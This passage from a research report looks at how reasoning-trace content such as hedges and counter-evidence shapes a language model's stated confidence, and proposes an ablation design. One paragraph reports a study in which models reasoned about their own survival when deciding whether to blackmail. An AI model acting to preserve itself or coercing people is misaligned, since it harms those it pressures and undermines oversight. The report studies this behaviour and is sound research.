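Testing every pair is impractical for long traces. The traces Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged about 144 sentences, which makes 10,296 pairs. Testing pairs can also miss content that three passages share. Experimenters therefore need to group passages by what they contribute.

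*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) describes a method that could help with joint removal. It graphs the trace, linking each step to a smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to derive it. However, the graph includes only one such set for each step. A step that follows from either Solon's dates alone or the size of his council alone would have two, and an experimenter would have to find both to remove them together.

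### Later text that still carries the removed content

If an experimenter deletes a calculation but leaves the rest of the trace, the result usually still appears a few lines below. The ablation by Yoon and colleagues had a mild form of this problem, because the conclusions in its hedge-free traces came from the original reasoning, which included the hedges.

Cutting everything after the passage removes later text that still reflects it, but also removes whatever the model would have written next. Having the model regenerate the text from the edit onward solves both problems. Bogdan and colleagues developed a version of this called resampling, using a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each problem.

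For every sentence $S$ in a trace, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from just before it, where the model wrote some other sentence $T$ instead. The replacement often said much the same as the original. They therefore kept only the continuations in which $T$ differed clearly in meaning, according to a model that converts sentences into vectors and compares them. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two distributions of final answers $A$:

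$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A \mid S)\,\bigr]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero for identical distributions. One of their problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Five digits of four bits each would give 20, but the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, so the answer is 19. Suppose a sentence mentions the leading zero, and that 80% of continuations give 19 when it is present and 50% when the model writes a different sentence in its place. The sentence's importance is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.22.

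The choice of method changed which sentences looked important. When the researchers interrupted the trace after each sentence and made the model answer, calculations had the largest effect. When they used resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more. A calculation may supply the answer but follow so inevitably from an earlier plan that the model will almost always redo it if it is removed. This difference is a reason to distrust any claim about expressions of doubt that rests only on interrupting traces.

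To apply resampling to stated confidence, an experimenter would replace the answer distributions with average confidence:

$$\Delta(S) = \mathbb{E}[C \mid T \not\approx S] - \mathbb{E}[C \mid S]$$

This also gives the direction of the change. The divergence can't be negative, so sampling noise alone pushes it above zero.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences, a single trace requires 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens if each covers half of a typical trace. Calibration measures require hundreds of questions, so an experimenter would have to resample only a few chosen positions in each of many traces.

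Removed content can also return in the regenerated text. If a remark about Pericles is deleted, the model may mention him again two sentences later. *Thought Branches* resampled again each time the content reappeared, and counted how many rounds it took to eliminate it. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds. Before this correction, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important to the decision to blackmail. Once the content was absent from the whole trace, sentences that made plans seemed more important than the rest.

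However, the remaining continuations are an unusual sample. If a model's reasoning expresses doubt in nine runs out of ten, the tenth may contain an especially good argument for the answer. The high stated confidence in that run would then come from the argument rather than from the absence of doubt. Resampling the same number of randomly chosen sentences would provide a comparison, but it wouldn't entirely remove this selection effect.

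### Changed accuracy and cancelling averages

If a model answers again after the edit, its accuracy may change, which changes its ECE even if its confidence doesn't. In the worst case, the phrase-suppression experiment by Ozaki and colleagues, one model became well calibrated while its accuracy fell to chance.

The marking rule can change how overconfident a model looks, even when its answers and stated confidence stay the same. Kim and Kang marked the same answers by a lenient rule and then by exact match, which lowered average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387. Because stated confidence was above accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and question set, the stricter marking alone made the models look 11 percentage points more overconfident.

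The usual control is to restore the original answer after editing the trace, and to report AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE. Restoring an answer has only a small effect. When Kim and Kang gave models their own answers again, average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any combination, though these models had no reasoning trace. An ablation effect of 0.01 or 0.02 is therefore too small to interpret without a condition that restores the answer but leaves the trace unedited.

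Even with fixed answers, rises and falls in confidence can cancel out in an average, as they can in TGS-self, the score from the masking experiment. Averaging the size of each question's change, regardless of direction, avoids this but requires a baseline, which a sham rewrite can provide.

### What the readout adds

The readout can change the result even when the trace and answer stay the same. Kim and Kang showed this most clearly for answer-token likelihood. They took answers that five models had written to four sets of questions when prompted for a guess and its probability, then measured the likelihood of the same answers after different prompts. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

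| Confidence measure | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood after the question alone | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Likelihood after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than likelihood does when the prompt is the question alone, but worse with the original prompt. The two ECE figures for likelihood are almost equal by coincidence. The average likelihood was too low with one prompt (0.149) and too high with the other (0.732).

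The request for a probability caused little of this change. With the rest of the setup fixed, instructing the model to give only a short guess raised the AUROC of likelihood from 0.549 to 0.722, while adding the request for a probability changed it by at most 0.033. Two prompts that look equally neutral can therefore give different results, so an ablation needs identical closing text in every condition.

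The response scale matters less for this finding, since the prompt changed the comparison about as much when models gave a percentage as when they gave a number from 0 to 1. But Llama-3-8B often left out the label before its percentage, and only 26% of its outputs remained usable. Editing the trace could disrupt the output format in the same way, and could do so mostly on hard questions. Experimenters should report the share of usable outputs for each condition and compare conditions only on questions that have usable outputs in all of them.

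For stated confidence itself, the scale can reverse a conclusion. Yoon and colleagues compared chat models with reasoning models from the same families, once with verbal grades and ranges and once with a bare probability. On NonambigQA, the results were:

| Family | ECE with grades: chat → reasoning | ECE with a bare probability: chat → reasoning | AUROC with a bare probability: chat → reasoning |
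|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (R1-Distill) | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |

The GLM reasoning model has the lower ECE by 0.037 when confidence is stated as a grade, but the higher ECE by 0.089 when it is stated as a bare probability. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model used for the ablation, also loses its ECE advantage with a bare probability. It keeps its AUROC advantage, so the finding that reasoning models better separate right from wrong answers is better supported than the finding that their confidence is closer to their accuracy.

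An ablation measures differences between conditions, so a readout that shifted every condition equally would not affect the result. The GLM figures show that the shift can differ between two models, and it could also differ between an original and an edited trace. Yoon and colleagues report their ablation only with verbal grades, but repeating it with a bare probability would require no new traces.

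The exact wording of the rated answer also affects stated confidence. In Kim and Kang's test on TriviaQA, the standard form of a correct answer received 0.152 more confidence than another accepted form. If a model answers "UK" before an edit and "United Kingdom" after it, a confidence change caused by the wording could be mistaken for an effect of the edit. Restoring the original answer string before the rating avoids this. Regenerated answers need to be grouped by meaning, then rated again in one standard form.

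Kim and Kang also recommend using paired intervals and calling one measure better only when the intervals support it. The choice of formula for estimating ECE mattered much less in their data, changing the comparison by 0.027 or less on average.

### A design that separates the explanations

The following design, which is this report's own proposal, tests whether stated confidence responds to hedges, to evidence against the answer, or only to length and wording. It requires an open model that writes full reasoning traces, along with about 1,000 recall questions and 1,000 questions that require reasoning, on which the model's accuracy is between 40% and 70%.

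The experimenter prepares these versions of each trace, which are the arms of the experiment:

| Arm | How to make it |
|---|---|
| Original | Leave the trace as the model wrote it |
| Sham rewrite | Have the same model reword each sentence, keeping the claims, hedges, order and length |
| Hedges removed | Delete hedges from the sham rewrite by a fixed list |
| Counter-evidence removed | Delete every passage in the sham rewrite that supports a rival answer or counts against the final one |
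| Random removal | Delete equally long text from the sham rewrite at similar positions, with a separate version to match each of the two removals above |

All the deletions start from the sham rewrite, so they share its wording and any knowledge the rewriter added. A fixed list identifies the hedges, so a second model's opinion of the answer can't affect that arm. The people or models labeling the counter-evidence shouldn't know which answers are right. They must also mark every repetition of it, since one leftover passage could preserve the effect. The random passages matched to the counter-evidence should contain about as many hedges as it does.

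For the fixed-answer readout, the experimenter restores the original answer after each version of the trace and records the expected confidence μ, once with verbal grades and once with a number from 0 to 100. The model processes each edited trace from the beginning, so it can't reuse activations stored from the unedited text.

For the regenerated readout, the model continues 20 times from just before the first passage of counter-evidence. In one condition, it writes freely. In another, the experimenter resamples every sentence that raises a rival answer, and in a control condition, the same number of randomly chosen sentences. The experimenter records how often the answer changes, the model's confidence in the new answer, and its confidence in the original answer when that answer is put back in. The experimenter also repeats this procedure for hedges.

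Confidence intervals should come from a paired bootstrap with 10,000 rounds that keeps all the arms and continuations of a question together. Suppose stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2 across 1,000 questions in each arm, and the arms correlate at 0.8. The 95% interval for a difference in means is then about ±0.008 with pairing and ±0.018 without it. Treating the 20 continuations of one question as independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

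The explanations predict different patterns when the answer is fixed:

| What confidence responds to | Sham minus original | Random removal minus sham | Hedges removed minus its random match | Counter-evidence removed minus its random match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | None | None | None | None |
| Wording | Change | None | None | None |
| Length | None | Change | None | None |
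| Hedges | None | Little | Rise | None |
| Counter-evidence | None | Little | None | Rise |

Several explanations may hold at once. Suppose average confidence is 0.70 with the original reasoning, 0.72 after the sham rewrite, 0.77 after removing random text matched to the counter-evidence, and 0.84 after removing the counter-evidence itself. A comparison with the original alone would attribute the full rise of 0.14 to removing the counter-evidence. Using the controls, we can attribute 0.02 of that rise to wording and 0.05 to the loss of text in general, which leaves 0.07 for the loss of the counter-evidence.

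A rise in confidence after passages are removed shows that confidence depends on them, but not that they made it more accurate. If counter-evidence is useful, removing it should raise confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones and lower AUROC. If hedges are mostly noise, removing them should leave AUROC unchanged or improve it. If a doubt matters only because it prompts a check, removing it would change confidence little when the answer is held fixed, but more when the trace is regenerated.

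The design can't separate the benefit of reconsidering from the benefit of the evidence that reconsidering adds to the text. An extra arm could state the same counter-evidence without any reconsidering. The experimenter should also test whether the model keeps its answer after each edit, since greater commitment to the answer could otherwise explain any rise.

### How far the results carry to larger models

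The experiments that edited traces and measured stated confidence used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable and are trained differently, so the published effect sizes are poor predictions for them. Even within one model family, effects change with size. When Yang and colleagues hid the trace, the base model's average confidence fell nearly twice as much at 8B as at 4B.

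*Thought Branches* appears to test the largest models of any published resampling experiment of this kind, including a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the full DeepSeek R1. The survival statements were the easiest to eliminate in all four models, the smallest of which has 32 billion parameters. This is some evidence that resampling results can hold across model sizes, but the experiment measured a decision about blackmail rather than a confidence rating.

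Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models over chat models grew with size. This is indirect evidence that written reasoning also helps larger models state their confidence, but it doesn't show which part of the trace is responsible. Sensitivity to the prompt didn't shrink with size. In three Qwen2.5 models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, changing the prompt moved the ECE comparison between likelihood and stated confidence by 0.337 to 0.359 on average, compared with 0.287 in Kim and Kang's main set of smaller models. None of those models reasoned before answering.

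For many closed models, outsiders can't run the proposed design. They would have to read the full trace, edit it and return it to the model as its own reasoning, but developers often release only a summary. Pasting an edited summary into a new conversation would instead test how the model judges an argument someone shows it. Without token probabilities, an outsider can still estimate expected confidence by averaging repeated ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.02.

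Strong models also make few errors on the usual questions, which makes AUROC estimates less precise. With 1,000 questions and a true AUROC of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.014 if half the answers are wrong and 0.03 if only 3% are. An experiment on a frontier model would need harder questions or many more of them. Developers have the full traces, weights and token probabilities for their own models, so they could run every arm of the design and publish the differences without releasing the traces.
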